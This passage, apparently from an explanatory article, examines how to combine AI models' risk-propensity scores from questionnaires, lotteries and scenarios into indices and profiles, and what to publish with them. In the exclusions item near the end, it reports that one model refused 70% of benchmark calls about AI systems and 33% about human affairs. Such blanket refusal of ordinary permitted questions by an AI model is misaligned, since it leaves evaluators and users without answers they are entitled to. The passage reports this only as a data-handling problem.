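| Claude Opus 5 | +1.32 | −0.92 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.10 | +0.50 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.58 | −0.67 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | −0.55 | +1.58 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.97 | +2.17 | 0.60 |

Opus 5 and Gemini 3 Flash have the same index score, slightly bolder than average. Opus 5 was bold on the questionnaire but cautious on the lotteries, while Gemini was close to average on the questionnaire and fairly bold on the lotteries. On the dilemmas from chat logs, Gemini wrote the riskiest advice of all 29 models. Based on the two models' scores on these dilemmas, the AI judge should call Gemini's answer riskier than Opus 5's about 80% of the time.

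GPT-5.4 mini is a worse case. It ranks fifth boldest of the 29 models on the index, but only GPT-5.6 Sol gave more cautious advice on the dilemmas that participants wrote.

Adding a component can also make an index predict less well. DOSPERT correlates at 0.53 with how much a model prefers risky advice, and the large lotteries correlate with it at −0.21. The correlation for the average of the two is

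(0.53 − 0.21) / √(2 + 2 × 0.03) = 0.22

So a developer who wanted to predict this preference would do better with the questionnaire alone.

Standardizing the scores also changes how much each measure contributes to the average. Without it, DOSPERT would supply about 87% of the variance in the average because its scores are more spread out. But standardizing can make tiny differences look large. On the small-stakes lotteries, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview scores 2.8 standard deviations above the average model, a difference of 45 cents on a $10 prize.

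An index based on a group of models measures how bold a model is relative to that group, so the score will change when the group does. For example, Opus 5's DOSPERT score is well above average for a model, but only 0.07 standard deviations above the average of the 547 people who took the same questionnaire.

### A profile instead of a single number

Mikaelson and colleagues, whose test suite comes from the research organization Rethink Priorities, describe each model with a profile of three measures calculated from 21 conditions. Eight conditions are versions of the token gamble with different recipients and consequences, and 13 are realistic scenarios such as the pension fund. In each condition, the model's score u is the position of its certainty equivalent between the worst and best payoffs, where 0.5 is risk-neutral.

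**Level** is the average of these scores:

level = Σwᵢuᵢ / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/(vᵢ + τ²)

Here vᵢ is the error variance in condition i, and τ² is the variance of the model's true scores between conditions. Precise scores get more weight than noisy ones. If the model behaves very differently across conditions, τ² is large relative to the error variances, and all conditions get almost equal weight.

Level is an exposure index, but its weights reflect statistical precision rather than importance to a user. When the conditions count equally, the token gamble supplies eight of the 21 parts and the pension fund only one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only in the pension scenario, so their levels are weak evidence of how they would manage a pension.

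**Domain sensitivity** is meant to show whether a model is cautious in some conditions and bold in others. The researchers count the conditions in which a model is clearly on one side of neutral, then calculate the share on the less common side. A model that is clearly cautious in ten conditions and clearly bold in two scores 2/12, or 0.17. The highest possible score is 0.5.

Every model scored zero, including Opus 5, whose caution varied greatly between scenarios. The measure only detects a change of direction, so a model that is slightly cautious about crops and extremely cautious about pensions also scores zero. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were clearly risk-averse in most conditions, so their zeros mean that none of the 21 conditions made either model clearly risk-seeking. A zero is less informative for models that were near neutral almost everywhere, because few of their conditions could count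 toward the score.

**Transition** describes how suddenly a model switches from the gamble to the sure amount. Two models can have the same certainty equivalent even if one switches within a single step of the ladder and the other becomes gradually more likely to take the sure amount. The researchers measure the range of u over which the probability of choosing the sure amount rises from 25% to 75%:

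width = 2 ln 3 / |β₁|

where β₁ is the steepness of the fitted curve. They then count the conditions in which this range covers at least one step of the ladder. The fitted curve allows for a preference for the first or second option, which could otherwise look like gradual switching. Apart from Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the models rarely or never switched gradually. A sudden switch makes a model easier to predict, while a gradual, more human one might suit an agent that acts on a user's preferences.

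### Subtracting a numeric baseline

Level uses the scores as they are, without subtracting what a model's response to the numbers alone would predict. To estimate that baseline, Mikaelson and colleagues offered each model 16 gambles with no story, combining four expected values (4, 20, 100 and 200 dollars) with four amounts of spread, and fitted

f = a + b·s + c·s² + d·log(EV) + e·s·log(EV)

where EV is the expected value, s is the standard deviation divided by the expected value, and the letters a to e are constants fitted for each model. They left out the terms with c and e when these did not improve the fit enough. The effect of a scenario is then u − f.

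The baseline matters more for some models than others. It varied by only 0.009 across the 16 gambles for GPT-5.6 Sol, but by 0.206 for GLM-5.2, which went from mild caution on small gambles to strong caution on large ones.

Raw and corrected scores can give different impressions of the same model. Llama 4 Maverick's raw scores were within 0.05 of neutral in 20 of the 21 conditions, so it looks risk-neutral. But it was cautious on gambles without a story, so all 21 corrected scores show a shift toward risk. The raw score is the better guide to the behavior a user will see, and the corrected score helps explain that behavior.

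The correction can also fail. Qwen3-8B had no usable baseline because its choices were too unstable on narrow gambles, and it took the sure amount at every step on the widest ones. Llama and Kimi K3 were closer to risk-neutral when the same gamble was in tokens instead of dollars, so using a dollar baseline overstates how much the token conditions changed their behavior.

### Scoring a model against an interval

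An average also depends on the mix of questions, so adding more questions that elicit gambling will change a model's average even if the model hasn't changed. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticize propensity scores for this and try to avoid it by giving each question its own ideal band, the interval in which a model's propensity θ leads to success.

Without further adjustment, the product of their rising and falling curves would have a lower peak for narrow intervals. The researchers reject this because a question that tolerates little bias isn't necessarily hard for an unbiased agent. For example, someone with no color preference can easily choose a blue pot with $101 over a red pot with $100, although even a slight preference for red would lead to the wrong choice. They therefore make the curve steeper when the interval is narrow, and scale it to peak at 1:

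a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

Here r is half the width of the interval, and a′ replaces the original steepness a. With these changes, the probability of success is 1 in the middle of the interval and roughly 0.5 at each edge.

Their risk example uses an interval from −3 to 1, where higher numbers mean more caution. If a is 1, an agent at −1 always succeeds, one at 0 succeeds about 90% of the time, one at 1 about 54%, and one at 2 17%. To score a model, the researchers find the θ that makes its pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. A model that succeeds when the interval's upper edge is 2 but fails when it is 1 will get a score between the two, much as a certainty equivalent lies between the amounts on either side of a switch point.

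The researchers tested 12 models on about 250 deliberately easy questions for each propensity. They also instructed each model to adopt each of seven levels of risk aversion, from −3 to +3. The measured scores correlated with the instructed levels at 0.90 or higher in 11 models, and at 0.41 in the other, a small Qwen model.

This shows that the scale responds to instructions, but not that it is accurate for a model without them. GPT-4o scored as risk-seeking (−1.34) without instructions, but it was the most risk-averse of the older models in the 21 conditions that Mikaelson and colleagues used. A developer would draw opposite conclusions from the two results. The questions differed, and the studies may have used different versions of GPT-4o. With the interval method, incompetence can also look like risk-taking, because a wrong answer caused by bad arithmetic still affects θ.

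The method still gives each model a single θ, so if a model takes more risks with money than with health, its θ will depend on the mix of questions. Estimating θ separately for each topic would reveal the difference.

### The battery of 28 propensities

In October 2026, Romero and colleagues released questions for applying this method to 28 propensities, grouped into survival, needs, personality, influence and values. The survival group includes risk aversion and temporal discounting, which is the tendency to value a reward less the longer it takes to arrive.

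GPT-4o wrote the battery's 8,376 questions, which are set in contexts such as financial advice and cybersecurity. Each question has three options. One serves the stated goal, one expresses the bias, and one is wrong for an unrelated reason. Each question is meant to separate two neighboring levels on the scale from −3 to +3. For example, a question might separate agents at −3 from those at −2, so all agents at −2 or above should choose correctly.

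GPT-5.1 checked the questions by judging the interval for each one without seeing the intended answer. Both ends of its interval matched the intended ones exactly for 30.5% of questions and were within one level for 83.2%. Agreement was lowest on questions meant to separate an unbiased agent from a slightly biased one, which matched exactly only about 8% of the time, compared with 52% to 60% for those separating the two most extreme levels. Since many current models are close to risk-neutral, the battery may be least accurate in the range where most of them fall.

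Romero and colleagues have not yet used the battery to score any model. The agreement between the two AI systems doesn't show that the intervals are right, because both worked from the same written definitions.

A developer could use the battery to build a broad profile, but should be careful about combining its scores. Some of the 28 propensities have very similar names and content, such as the need for power and power as a value. The researchers treat them as separate because studies of people do, but say their validity needs more testing. If models' scores on them are nearly identical, including both would inflate an index, just as including a reworded copy of a task would.

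### Matching the index to the decision

| Purpose | Suitable measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models on risk-taking in general | Trait index | Different kinds of task that correlate across models |
| Choosing a model for one domain | Score for that domain, or an exposure index weighted by planned use | Situations that resemble the work |
| Tracking versions of a model | Profile, or an index with fixed contents | The same tests, weights and comparison group each time |
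| Setting a safety threshold | A separate limit for each important situation | An absolute scale and a link to real behavior |

Current evidence doesn't support a general ranking that combines surveys and lotteries, because the two barely correlate. An index of surveys alone could rank models on what surveys measure, but its name should make clear that it only uses surveys.

A profile can show changes between model versions that an average would miss. Llama 4 Maverick was more cautious than Llama 3.3 on gambles without a story, but the two models behaved similarly in most scenarios. A developer would see a large change if they tracked only the gambles, and almost none if they tracked only the scenarios.

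Averages are especially unsuitable for safety limits, because caution in one situation can offset recklessness in another. A model that scored 0.20 in 19 conditions and 0.90 in the other two would average 0.27, which looks cautious. The developer should instead set a limit for each important situation. Using the highest score instead of the average would catch the reckless behavior, but measurement noise tends to inflate the highest score. If a model's true score were the same in all 21 conditions and each measurement had a standard error of 0.03, the highest score would be about 0.06 too high on average.

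The interval model suits cases with both an upper and a lower limit. But success on its questions usually means the best expected outcome, so a developer whose users want more caution than that would have to write new intervals.

### What to publish with an index

Someone who publishes a composite index should give readers enough information to take it apart:

- **Components.** List every test, with its exact wording and settings, and each model's score on it. Readers can then see that Opus 5 and Gemini 3 Flash reach 0.20 in different ways.
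- **Weights.** Explain the choice and show what happens under reasonable alternatives. If the weight on DOSPERT rises from 25% to 75%, Opus 5's index score goes from −0.36 to 0.76 and it moves from well below Gemini 3 Flash to well above it.
- **Intervals.** Give the uncertainty of each component and of the total, including variation between wordings as well as between runs.
- **Correlations.** Publish the correlation for every pair of components, along with the number of models and developers. An average alone can conceal separate clusters or near-copies.
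- **Exclusions.** State the rules and count what they removed. Refusals need their own count. In the tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 70% of calls in scenarios about AI systems and 33% in those about human affairs, so an average of its remaining answers would give too much weight to human affairs.
- **A held-out prediction.** Fix the components and weights, then predict the behavior of models that played no part in choosing them. Compare the result with predictions from the best single component and from the developer's name. If the index doesn't beat both, combining the tests has not improved the prediction.
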